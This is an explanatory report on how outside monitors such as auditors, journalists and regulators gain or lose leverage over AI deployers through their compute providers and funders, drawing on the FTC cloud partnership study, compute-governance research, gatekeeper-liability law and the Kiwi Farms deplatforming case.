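# How outside monitors gain or lose leverage over AI compute providers when a deployment has one supplier or several

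## Who watches the computing behind an AI deployment, and who supplies it?

Large AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which most organisations that use these systems rent rather than own. A company that uses an AI model to answer its phones depends on other firms for the model and the machines, and usually on the investors or lenders who financed both. If one of these parties pulls out, the system stops or has to move.

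This dependence matters to *outside monitors*, the people or bodies that gather evidence on how an AI system is built or used and are independent of both the organisation that runs it and the firms that supply it. They include auditors, journalists, campaign groups and government inspectors. Most of them cannot switch anything off, but they can bring evidence to somebody who can, and put pressure on that party to act. If it does nothing, it may lose customers, face a regulator's investigation or worry its bank. A monitor's *leverage* is how much it can make a party lose, directly or through others, for refusing its demand.

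Researchers have published little that directly addresses whether a monitor has more leverage when a system has one supplier or several. Research on computing as a point of control over AI mostly concerns governments, while research on AI suppliers mostly concerns competition between companies. An answer has to combine the two and rely partly on inference.

### From the chip to the user

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most AI developers use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A *compute provider* operates or rents out the data-centre hardware that AI systems need. The biggest are the cloud businesses of Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses this hardware to train a model. A *deployer* then makes the model available to its customers or staff. The *deployment* is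 the AI system in operation for a particular user or purpose, together with the computing it runs on. A *supplier* is any party whose chips, data-centre capacity, cloud service or model the deployment needs.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, mentions an example in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). DoorDash, a food-delivery company, built a voice assistant on Anthropic's Claude, which it reaches through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers many developers' models on one platform. The callers are the users, DoorDash is the deployer, Anthropic supplies the model and Amazon supplies the computing. Amazon also designs AI chips, and by late 2024 it had announced investments of $8 billion in Anthropic. Those investments make it a *funder* too, meaning a lender, investor, donor or public body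 whose money the deployment or its data centre needs. One company can therefore supply the computing, design chips and fund the model developer.

The supply chain also has few companies near the top. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point to concentrated market shares both in advanced chips and among compute providers, and they attribute the consolidation among providers to economies of scale. Microsoft's spending makes that explanation plausible, since its capital expenditure reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Heim and colleagues see the concentration as an opportunity because each large provider serves several AI companies and can screen all of them.

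### The monitors

Auditors check a company's records and systems against a stated standard. They may see a great deal, but the company usually pays them and decides what they can access. On their own, they can penalize the company only by issuing a bad report or refusing to sign a good one.

Evaluators with ordinary access test a model through the same interface as any customer. They learn how the model behaves under test, but not who is using it or for what. An *embedded evaluator* has access inside an AI company close to that of an employee, and can also look at training, internal use and safety work before release, but the company grants that access and can end it.

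Journalists work from leaked documents, procurement records and people willing to talk. They can find a deployment that nobody meant to disclose, which an evaluator testing a public model cannot. They often get only part of the story and cannot compel anyone to disclose the rest. Campaign groups gather evidence in much the same way and add organised pressure through complaints to regulators, shareholder resolutions, lawsuits and appeals to a supplier's own staff.

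Inspectors act under a statute, which can give them the power to demand documents. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, for example, lets the agency order companies to file reports and answer specific questions. In January 2024, the FTC began a study by sending such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet. The answers, which arrived through September 2024, included contracts and internal strategy papers that no reporter had seen. But the law protects commercial secrets, so when staff published the study, they blacked out many passages and described others without naming the company. Readers learn that "at least one partnership" contains a clause, but not which one. A study of this kind also cannot, by itself, stop a company from doing what it describes.

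None of these monitors can take a model off a server alone. A compute provider can.

### What a compute provider can see and do

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do in preventing money laundering and airlines do in passenger security, and they describe four roles for these providers.

As a *securer*, the provider guards the buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) or its training data. Heim and colleagues think current measures are probably good enough against opportunistic attackers and almost certainly inadequate against state-backed ones. As a *record keeper*, it stores information about customers and their computing use, most of which it already needs for billing, so that investigators can trace responsibility after an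 accident. As a *verifier*, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that the work on the machines matches what they declared. This includes know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier establishes who its customers are, who owns them and what they intend to do. As an *enforcer*, it restricts a customer's access to computing.

How well a provider can fill the last two roles depends on what it sees. Heim and colleagues compiled the following account from privacy policies, public documents and conversations with providers.

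| Information | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP address | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Billing data | Type of hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Measurements across a cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
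| Measurements inside each machine | How hard the chips and their memory work | Some providers do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Nothing to disguise |

The upper rows support two useful estimates, and the first is the kind of work being done. A very large training run in 2024 would show up as tens of thousands of chips under fairly constant load, with heavy, regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 AI jobs distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The studies also included no customers trying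 to hide what they were running.

The other estimate is quantity. For a customer that has rented a set of chips, an upper limit on the computing available to it is

$$C = \sum_i P_i \, t_i \, u$$

where $P_i$ is the peak speed of chip $i$ in operations per second, $t_i$ the time for which the customer holds it and $u$ the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. President Biden's executive order on AI of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. By the estimate of Heim and colleagues, a run of that size needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, with $u$ at 34%. Few customers rent on that scale, so the billing system alone picks them out.

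But a provider can only add up the computing done on its own machines. A developer could split a model's training between two providers and keep each share below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, and to report in a common format so that somebody can combine the reports.

The main blind spot is in the bottom row of the table. A provider that rents out bare hardware does not normally know which model a customer runs on it, what data went into the model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data except to maintain the machines or when the law compels them. Confidential computing, in which the chip produces proof of a fact about a job without exposing the rest, might one day fill part of the gap. The blind spot is smaller on services like Bedrock, because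 the cloud hosts ready-made models and knows which one a customer calls. Heim and colleagues leave such services outside their definition of a compute provider.

In the scheme that Heim and colleagues designed with regulators in mind, the provider knows who pays and how much computing runs, but not what the system does to people. This suggests a role for outside monitors. A reporter with documents from inside the deployer may know how the system affects people without knowing which data centre is involved. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can act on information from elsewhere, such as intelligence from law enforcement. Extending this to journalists and campaigners is an inference, but the mechanism is the same.

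A provider can act against a customer without closing the account. It can refuse capacity for a large training run until the customer shows that it has notified the government. It can slow the customer's access, or hold certain jobs until someone reviews them. It can also reduce the amount of computing it offers, charge a penalty, or shut down only the workload that caused concern. As a last resort, it can close the account and report the customer to the authorities. It may base these actions on a law or on its own *usage conditions*, which are the limits it sets on the use of its product in its terms of service or a negotiated contract.

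Milder steps are harder for a provider to take than closing an account. Providers often close accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, but they rate action against one particular model as impossible at present unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data. So a provider that wants to stop only the offending system has to learn from someone which system that is. Without good outside evidence, it may realistically have to choose between cutting off everything and doing nothing, and it will tend to do nothing if the customer is valuable.

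### One supplier by choice, one by necessity

A threat to cut off a deployment's computing has little force if the deployer can move to another supplier within days. In the terms industrial buyers use, a deployment is *single-source* if it uses one supplier although others could replace it, and *sole-source* if it uses one supplier because no other could replace it quickly enough to be useful.

A firm that buys OpenAI's models only through Azure has a single source for hosting, and it also depends on OpenAI for the model itself. All three big American clouds have offered the models since October 2026, when OpenAI announced that they were coming to Google Cloud (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026), but the firm may have good reasons to stay with Microsoft. A developer that has written its software for Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs, also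 has a single source. As FTC staff observed, Amazon makes those chips available only through its own cloud, and the software that drives them works only with Amazon's chips. Amazon therefore remains the developer's sole source until the developer changes its cloud and rewrites part of its code.

That distinction depends mostly on the phrase "in useful time", and there is very little evidence on how long a move takes. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure. FTC staff infer that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later, from one code change labelled "move to azure" in the public repository of an old model. The change shows that some work was unfinished, but not that OpenAI was stuck until then. OpenAI was also moving to a partner at its own pace, whereas a deployer whose supplier had just cut it off would hurry and would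 probably accept a worse service for a while.

Chips and code can turn a single source into a sole one, and so can a contract or a shortage of capacity at every other provider.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC study is the fullest public account of the contracts between cloud providers and AI developers. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC's summary. Each cloud provider also develops AI models that may compete with its partner's.

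The contracts differed on exclusivity. Microsoft and OpenAI had said publicly that Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. Several partnerships limited the developer's freedom to work with other clouds or share benefits with them. At least one required the model versions on the partner's cloud to keep pace with those on the developer's own service, so the developer could not launch a new model on its own service first.

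The control rights were weaker. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. According to press accounts, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. FTC staff add that the companies differed in how much they had used such rights.

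The developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement that FTC staff call "circular spending". Under a September 2023 contract, for instance, Anthropic reportedly had to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years. Staff saw a risk that spending commitments, exclusivity and the cost of moving data and code would together turn developers into long-term customers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in".

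The findings on information may matter most to a monitor. An ordinary provider sees little beyond usage and billing records, but a partner could see much more. At least one cloud received its developer's customer counts and weekly revenue figures, and at least one partnership let engineers from one company work inside the other and spend most of their time on the partner's projects. A cloud in that position would find it hard to claim it didn't know what its customer was doing. It would also have a stake in the customer's success. The rights that staff list are commercial, and a right to hear about a coming product is much weaker than a right to stop a harmful use.

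This staff report does not claim that anyone broke the law, and it warns against applying its findings to other partnerships. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supports the report only in part. The report's evidence on the companies stops in September 2024, and the most exclusive of the three relationships has since become less exclusive.

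### Who supplied whom in late 2026

OpenAI's exclusivity with Microsoft covered both the computing OpenAI bought and the clouds through which it could sell. These two restrictions ended at different times.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced in July 2019 that Microsoft would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity to 2023, when the companies renewed it. It also reports that in January 2025 they dropped the exclusivity clause but kept many other terms, including those on OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build its models into their software. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a multi-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. Microsoft thought this might breach its remaining exclusive rights and considered legal action in March 2026, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive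 partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models*. OpenAI's plan to offer its products on AWS triggered new talks, according to reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement. By Microsoft's account, OpenAI may now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Azure remains the primary cloud and gets OpenAI's products first, unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud by then, so the amendment partly reflected existing arrangements.

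OpenAI has therefore gone from one cloud to at least three. A monitor cannot infer from this how quickly OpenAI could do without any one of them, because a contract's dollar value is a poor guide to where the work runs on a given day or how much of it could move within a week. The episode does show that exclusive terms can give way when a customer has enough money and a willing second supplier. OpenAI strained against its terms for over a year, and the exclusive supplier considered a lawsuit before settling for priority instead of exclusivity.

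Anthropic used more than one cloud provider throughout the period that the FTC studied. It had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and in November 2025 Anthropic and Microsoft announced that Anthropic would also buy capacity on Azure. Yet its suppliers are not interchangeable. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Google also designs AI chips that only its own cloud offers. According to press reporting quoted by FTC staff, a shift to Trainium could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds or lease its own data centres. A developer can therefore have three suppliers overall but only one for a particular model.

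Other developers use their own hardware. Google trains its Gemini models on chips that it designs, in data centres that it operates, and rents the surplus to others. Meta mostly keeps its computing for internal use, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centres for its own models. In these cases the compute provider and the developer are the same company, so a monitor has no separate provider to complain to. For Meta and xAI, the main outside supplier of computing is the chip maker, and the remaining supplier pressure comes from any conditions Nvidia sets. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and insist that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing "internal".

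A company that owns data centres can still run short of capacity. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*, reports that in June 2026 Microsoft turned to AWS, its largest rival, for extra computing power for GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, because demand had outgrown what Azure could supply. GitHub needs much besides AI chips, so this is only indirect evidence about the market for them. Reports of AI chip shortages go back further. In late 2023 developers reported waits of several months to rent the chips on the big clouds. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity, and Amazon's management said much the same that October.

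When compute is scarce, a deployer threatened with being cut off may find that other providers have no spare capacity, which pushes a single-source arrangement towards a sole-source one. The provider also has less to fear from losing the customer. One cloud provider in the FTC study concluded in an internal document that if its AI partner could not pay, it could resell the capacity or use it in-house, and would at least get its money back.

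## How does the number of suppliers change what a monitor can achieve?

Take a deployer that breaks one of its supplier's usage conditions, for example by running a kind of surveillance that the terms of service forbid. It gains something from the breach, and it risks losing its supply. Let $G$ be the gain, $d$ the chance that somebody detects the breach, $a$ the chance that a supplier then acts, and $L$ the deployer's loss when the supply stops. A deployer that weighs gains against losses will keep to the condition if

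$$G < d \times a \times L$$

The supplier has a calculation of its own. Let $S$ be what inaction costs it once the evidence is out, such as a fine, customers who leave or staff who resign. Let $R$ be the profit it would lose with the account, and $K$ the contract penalties for ending the service early. It acts if

$$S > R + K$$

A monitor can rarely observe these amounts, so it has to treat $a$ as the chance that $S$ exceeds $R + K$. Gathering evidence raises $d$, while publicity and complaints to regulators raise $S$. The two formulas simplify ideas from law and economics and do not come from any study of AI suppliers.

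The legal side of this goes back to Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examines when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it. "Gatekeeper liability" is his term for the liability of private parties that can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. A cloud provider fits that description because its customer cannot run the system without it. Where the law makes a gatekeeper liable, $S$ includes damages or a fine. Elsewhere $S$ is mostly reputational damage, much of which a monitor has to create.

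The loss $L$ depends on the deployer's *outside option*, the economists' term for what a party can fall back on if a relationship ends. A rough version is

$$L = M + \ell \, T$$

where $M$ is the cost of moving, $T$ the number of days without service and $\ell$ the loss per day. With $M = 5$ and $\ell = 1$, a deployer that needs 95 days to get running elsewhere loses 100, and one that needs five days loses 10. Both may have had exactly one supplier on the day of the cut-off. The deployer that needed 95 days had a sole source, and the other had only a single source.

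Customers have a commercial reason to keep $L$ low. Once a company has rewritten its software for one supplier's chips, the supplier can raise its price, because the customer would lose that work by leaving. Economists call this *hold-up*. A careful customer protects itself in advance by lining up another supplier, which shortens $T$, or by signing a long contract with heavy penalties for early termination, which raises $K$. Both precautions also weaken the monitor, even if the customer takes them only to avoid hold-up.

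### One cloud provider or three

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a monitor has already found and published the breach, so $d$ can be ignored for now. The deployer loses 100 if it is fully cut off, and each supplier acts with probability 0.3, whatever the others do.

With one supplier, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 100 = 30$.

Now give the deployer three equal cloud providers, each with enough spare capacity to absorb the others' load. If one or two leave, the deployer pays 10 for the trouble of moving work around. It loses the full 100 only if all three leave, which has a probability of $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The chance that one or two leave is 0.63, so the expected loss is

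$$0.027 \times 100 + 0.63 \times 10 = 9$$

The monitor has lost more than two thirds of its leverage, although every supplier is exactly as willing to act as before.

If the other providers are full, each departure takes down a third of the service and causes a loss of 33.3. On average 0.9 of the three suppliers leave, so the expected loss is back at 30. Extra suppliers therefore protect the deployer only when they can cover for one another, and in a shortage of AI chips a deployer with three clouds may be about as exposed as a deployer with one. Having three suppliers instead of one raises the chance of losing some service from 30% to 66% but lowers the chance of losing all of it from 30% to 2.7%, so a deployer that fears a total shutdown above all would still feel safer with three.

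A rule could also require all three providers to leave together once the monitor's finding meets an agreed standard. The expected loss is then 100 times the probability that they follow the rule, or 60 if that probability is 0.6.

A deployment can also depend on suppliers at different layers. Either Anthropic or Amazon, for example, could interrupt DoorDash's voice assistant. If a deployment needs three such suppliers and cannot replace any of them quickly enough, one refusal is enough to stop it. If each supplier independently has a 0.3 chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66. With a loss of 100 if the deployment stops, the expected loss is about 66.

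| Arrangement | Expected loss once the breach is known | Expected loss if the chance of detection is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 30 | 6 |
| Three clouds that can cover for each other | 9 | 1.8 |
| Three clouds with no spare capacity | 30 | 6 |
| Three clouds under a joint rule, honoured with probability 0.6 | 60 | 12 |
| Three layers, each indispensable | 66 | 13 |

A deployer that values a breach at 5 would lose on average by committing it with one supplier, where the expected loss is 6, but would gain with three clouds that can cover for each other. The number of suppliers is therefore of little use in judging a monitor's leverage without knowing whether the suppliers can replace each other or depend on each other.

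### Waiting for somebody else to act

The example assumes that each supplier decides alone. In practice, each will look at what the others do, and how this affects the monitor again depends on whether the suppliers are side by side or in layers.

*Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, gives an example of two factories on a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and one filter is enough to keep the lake clean. If neither installs one, contamination does harm worth 10, and the factories split the liability and pay 5 each. Neither will spend 6 to avoid paying 5, so neither installs a filter, even though one would prevent harm worth 10 at a cost of 6.

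Suppliers in layers are in a similar position. One refusal stops the system, so the model developer and the cloud provider can each leave it to the other to refuse. This free-riding lowers the figure of 66 in the table. But three indispensable suppliers would still give the monitor more than one supplier does unless free-riding cut each supplier's readiness to act from 0.3 to about 0.11.

Guttel and colleagues then change one fact, so that a single unfiltered factory is enough to contaminate the lake and both must filter to prevent the harm. If the law makes polluters pay whether or not they were careless, a factory whose neighbour does nothing still prefers to do nothing and pay 5. But if the neighbour installs a filter, the remaining polluter would owe the whole 10, so it will spend 6 on its own filter instead. Either both factories or neither may filter, depending on what each expects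 the other to do.

Clouds that can replace each other resemble this second lake, since the deployment continues until the last one leaves. A cloud that stays after the others leave takes all the blame. So a monitor may make no progress for months, and then one departure may lead the rest to leave. Guttel and colleagues write about parties that are legally liable for the harm. Applying their argument to suppliers that mostly fear bad press is an inference, and it holds only if blame is divided among suppliers roughly as damages would be. They also warn that such parties can take too much care, as when both factories filter at a total cost of 12 to prevent harm worth 10. Suppliers could likewise drop a customer over a breach that did not justify it.

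*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies a related problem in economics, in which several *principals* try to influence one *agent*. In one example, several levels of government tax the same firm and also want it to pollute less, but cannot observe its actions. Each principal announces, without consulting the others, what it will pay for each possible result. The agent adds up the offers and chooses what to do.

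Whatever the agent ends up doing, the principals together pay the least that would have induced it. But they may induce too little. Bernheim and Whinston show this for an agent that dislikes risk, in cases where more effort requires larger rewards for the outcomes that already pay best. The effort $e_0$ that the agent then chooses satisfies

$$V'(e_0) = (J-1)\, k(e_0)$$

$J$ is the number of principals, and $V(e)$ is their joint gain from effort $e$ after they have paid the agent. The term $k(e)$ is the extra reward, averaged over outcomes at their current probabilities, that the principals must add to get slightly more effort. With one principal, the right-hand side is zero, so the principal raises effort until more would bring no further gain. Three principals stop while slightly more effort would still raise their joint gain at a rate of $2k$, because each gets only a third of the benefit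 but weighs it against the whole extra reward.

Suppose the principals are suppliers and the agent is their common customer. A supplier that pays for an audit, or offers a discount for good conduct, bears the whole cost, but the other suppliers also benefit from the customer's better behavior. Each supplier will therefore spend too little on such measures. This underspending disappears if the customer is indifferent to risk, which may be nearly true of a very large company, or if it already wants to do what the suppliers jointly prefer.

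Bernheim and Whinston also assume that every principal can veto the agent's participation, whatever the others offer. This assumption fits suppliers in layers. Three clouds that can replace each other have no veto, so the monitor faces both free-riding and a weaker threat.

In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort study interest groups that lobby one policymaker. Competition among the groups is efficient if the policymaker can also pay a group that a reform hurts. If payments can go only from the groups to the policymaker, the outcome is inefficient and free-riding occurs. Cloud suppliers are probably closer to the second case, because they can withhold service or offer a discount but will seldom get compensation from a customer that broke a safety condition.

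### Smaller accounts and more records

So far, more clouds have mostly meant less leverage. Two effects go the other way.

A supplier that earns a third of the revenue has a third as much to lose by acting. Suppose that $S$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100, and that the account and its penalties are together worth 70 to a sole supplier. The supplier then acts only if $S$ exceeds 70, which has probability 0.3, as in the example. With three clouds, each has about 23 at stake, so each acts with probability 0.77. Even if the clouds can cover for each other, the expected loss is about 50, compared with 30 with a sole supplier.

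This works only if each supplier's cost of inaction stays the same when the revenue is split among several suppliers. If a newspaper spreads its criticism over three companies and each takes a third of the damage, $S$ shrinks in proportion to the account, and the probability returns to 0.3. Between these extremes, each of the three clouds has to act with a probability of about 0.61 for the monitor to do as well as with one supplier at 0.3. A monitor has some control over this because it can concentrate the blame by naming one supplier at a time.

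Evidence is the other effect. Three suppliers keep three sets of records and employ three sets of people who might talk. If each set gives a monitor a 0.2 chance of detecting the breach, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$$

Multiplying this probability by the expected loss of 9 gives 4.4, which is much closer to the 6 that a single supplier produces. With this help, each cloud needs only about a 0.37 probability of acting for the monitor to break even. But each set of records covers only part of the work, which may not look like a breach on its own. If the chance that each set reveals a breach falls to 0.07, the chance that at least one of the three does is 0.20, and the monitor has gained nothing.

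### When suppliers left one after another

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured what happened when one supplier after another dropped Kiwi Farms, an online forum whose members organise harassment campaigns. In August 2022 a member made a false report of murders that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. On 22 August the activist began a public campaign to make suppliers drop the site.

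The campaign's main target was Cloudflare, which protected the forum against attacks that flood a site with traffic. On 31 August Cloudflare said it should not police content and would rather act on a court order. On 3 September it ended the service, citing an immediate threat to human life. The forum moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. Another protection firm, DiamWall, dropped it on 15 September. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in October, when one of the world's largest network operators blocked it. It came back both times and ended up on a hosting company that the forum's owner had founded. By the end of 2022 its posts and active users were down by about half. Vu and colleagues add that it later returned to its old level of activity, before moving mainly to the dark web in mid-2023.

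The forum had only one protection firm at a time, but it was less vulnerable than this made it seem because other firms could replace it. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of hosting providers banned the forum without reducing its overall activity. When DiamWall left, it pointed out that the forum could find another provider. A supplier that believes this has less reason to act, since leaving will cost it money and change little.

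The departures also came too close together to look independent, which favours the monitor. In the three-cloud example, suppose one provider moves first with probability 0.3, each of the others follows it with probability 0.8, and nobody moves otherwise. The expected loss is then about 20 instead of 9. Perfect imitation would bring it back to 30.

Suppliers need continued pressure to follow one another in dropping a customer, and campaigners tire. Vu and colleagues counted nearly 900 posts under the campaign's hashtag on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none two weeks after that. When the forum went down, the activist declared it dead and moved on, but its operators kept working. A monitor can stop once it persuades a sole supplier, but if there are several, it has to keep the public interested until the last one withdraws.

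The case may not apply directly to AI. A forum runs on ordinary servers, and its owner can keep a full copy. A deployment that needs thousands of scarce chips can move to fewer providers, so losing a supplier should hurt it more. But most sites Cloudflare serves pay it nothing, while a cloud provider would lose far more revenue by dropping a large AI customer, so it would probably resist pressure longer.

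### Splitting the work

A deployer can also use several suppliers to keep any one of them from noticing a breach. It can split a training run among them to stay below a reporting threshold, or split the requests to a finished model, which is easier because any data centre with a copy of the model can answer any of them.

A customer can also divide the work by function. One cloud provider could store telephone recordings, another could transcribe them, and a third could run the model that picks out people to investigate. Each provider would see an ordinary job. Heim and colleagues list this general kind of evasion as an open problem for their methods of telling jobs apart, and they warn that AI work may move to countries with laxer oversight.

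The same problem arises in corporate fraud. Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, criticises earlier theory for assuming either that one gatekeeper watches a transaction or that each of several could stop a fraud alone. In real transactions, lawyers, bankers and accountants each do part of the work, which leaves gaps between them. Tuch proposes making them cooperate. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, adds that gatekeepers may never become suspicious unless they first pool what they know.

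A source inside the deployer may be able to see the whole deployment. A monitor that shows each provider what the others are doing makes it harder for any of them to claim ignorance.

### Getting suppliers to act together

In the example, a joint rule honoured with probability 0.6 raised the expected loss to 60, assuming that the suppliers honour or break it as a group. If each supplier instead decides independently whether to honour it, still with probability 0.6, all three leave only 22% of the time, and the expected loss is about 29 when the clouds can cover for each other. A pledge that each supplier can quietly ignore therefore gives the monitor no more leverage than a single supplier that leaves with probability 0.3.

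Bernheim and Whinston describe two arrangements that restore what the principals would achieve by cooperating fully. In one, a body above the principals pays each of them according to the outcome and never deals with the agent. The closest equivalent for cloud providers would be a regulator that fines every provider whose customer commits a proven breach. In the other, the principals deal only with an intermediary, which makes the agent a single offer. An industry body that held all the suppliers' termination rights would work this way, but only if no supplier could make a private deal with the customer. A cloud provider that voted to cut off a customer and then sold it capacity through a reseller would undo the arrangement.

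Clothing brands signed a binding agreement of roughly this type, the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety. Competition law is an obstacle for competing clouds. Bernheim and Whinston note that the law forbids explicit cooperation between firms in the same industry that use a common agent, and an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer could be forbidden for the same reason. Guttel and colleagues also find that basic rules of American contract and tort law discourage such coordination, and they suggest amending them.

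Suppliers could report to one place instead of agreeing with each other. Tuch's 2017 article assesses a proposal by the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modeled on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report suspicions about a client to a regulator, and in return would gain immunity from later lawsuits. The threshold for reporting is low, so a gatekeeper would have to report early, before it grew close to the client. The regulator would also see all the reports together.

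It is hard to decide how far the immunity should go. Under narrow immunity, a gatekeeper that reports a suspicion has admitted that it saw warning signs, and a court may then expect it to investigate more thoroughly. Broad immunity would let the gatekeeper file a report and stop looking. A cloud provider would face the same problem, and broad immunity might produce many reports to a regulator while customers continued the reported conduct. Tuch still supports the proposal and would extend it so that gatekeepers on the same transaction also share information with each other.

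Contract terms can also lower the cost of acting. *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) describes American rules that require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with other companies, and to pressure or punish companies that break the rules. A cloud contract with such a clause would reduce $K$, because the provider could suspend a customer without breaching the contract. The article warns that a badly designed scheme gives these firms unaccountable power.

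### Where the model fails

The formula $d \times a \times L$ suggests that a monitor always gains when the cut-off would hurt more. This fails when other people depend on the deployment. If a hospital runs its admissions on an AI system, a cut-off harms patients, and the supplier will take the blame for that. The supplier's condition becomes

$$S > R + K + H$$

where $H$ is the cost to the supplier of the harm that its own departure causes. As $L$ grows, $H$ usually grows with it and $a$ falls. If a cut-off costs ten times as much, 1,000 instead of 100, but the supplier will act with a probability of only 0.02, the expected loss drops from 30 to 20. A government ministry or a power company may be able to break conditions openly, because nobody dares to switch it off.

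The forum Kiwi Farms is a small example of a supplier hesitating to cut off a customer with few alternatives, even though nobody's life depended on the forum staying up. Harica, a Greek organization, is one of only two that issue certificates to secure sites on the dark web. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates over harassment linked to suicides, and gave the forum three days to find another issuer. A day later it postponed the decision until the police had investigated, because the forum had so few alternatives. By contrast, most of the forum's suppliers that had many competitors had stopped serving it.

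A second supplier can strengthen the monitor's position when the system is critical. Either supplier can leave without shutting the service down, so $H$ is small and a supplier may be more willing to leave. The deployer then only has to move to the other supplier, but a small penalty that will be imposed may deter more than a large one that won't. The last remaining supplier is in Harica's position, and the monitor should not expect it to leave too. A supplier can also keep $H$ low by ending only some services, as Microsoft did in 2025 with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

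The gatekeeper model also fails when the supplier depends on the customer. Tuch lists this among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability, since gatekeepers are paid by the clients they are meant to watch. Cloud providers that partner with AI developers also have a stake in their customers. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose the account and reduce the value of its own investment.

A cloud provider that has invested in a customer keeps that stake when the customer moves work to another cloud. If Anthropic shifted a third of its computing from Amazon to Google, Amazon would have less business to lose but the same investment to protect. Google also holds shares in Anthropic. A monitor would have two large suppliers able to act, but as investors both would have a reason not to.

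## Does a monitor gain when several funders stand behind it?

A lender has less reason to overlook a company's misconduct than a cloud provider that owns shares in it. The lender earns a fixed return however fast the company grows and can lose everything it lent, so bad news tends to worry it sooner than it worries a shareholder. A monitor can therefore gain leverage through the company's funding, separately from its supply of computing.

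Pressure from lenders also works more slowly. A cloud provider can stop a system within minutes, but a finished data centre keeps running after its lender loses patience, so lenders have most influence over computing capacity that has not been built yet.

### What a loan lets a funder demand

A large loan comes with *covenants*, which are promises the borrower must keep for as long as it owes money. Some are financial, such as keeping income above a set multiple of the repayments. Others concern conduct, such as obeying the law. A borrower that breaks a covenant and does not fix the breach in time is in default, and the lender may then stop lending and demand repayment. The borrower must also report regularly on matters such as its accounts and main customers. Lenders often release the money in stages, called drawdowns, and check before each one that the borrower has met certain conditions.

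When a lender pays out a loan in stages, its threats weaken as the money goes out. Suppose it lends 100 in four stages of 25 and could always recover 60% of the debt by selling the data centre. After the first stage, it can still withhold 75 and would lose 10 by calling a default. After the last stage, it has nothing left to withhold and would lose 40. A monitor with the same evidence will therefore have more leverage after the first stage than after the last.

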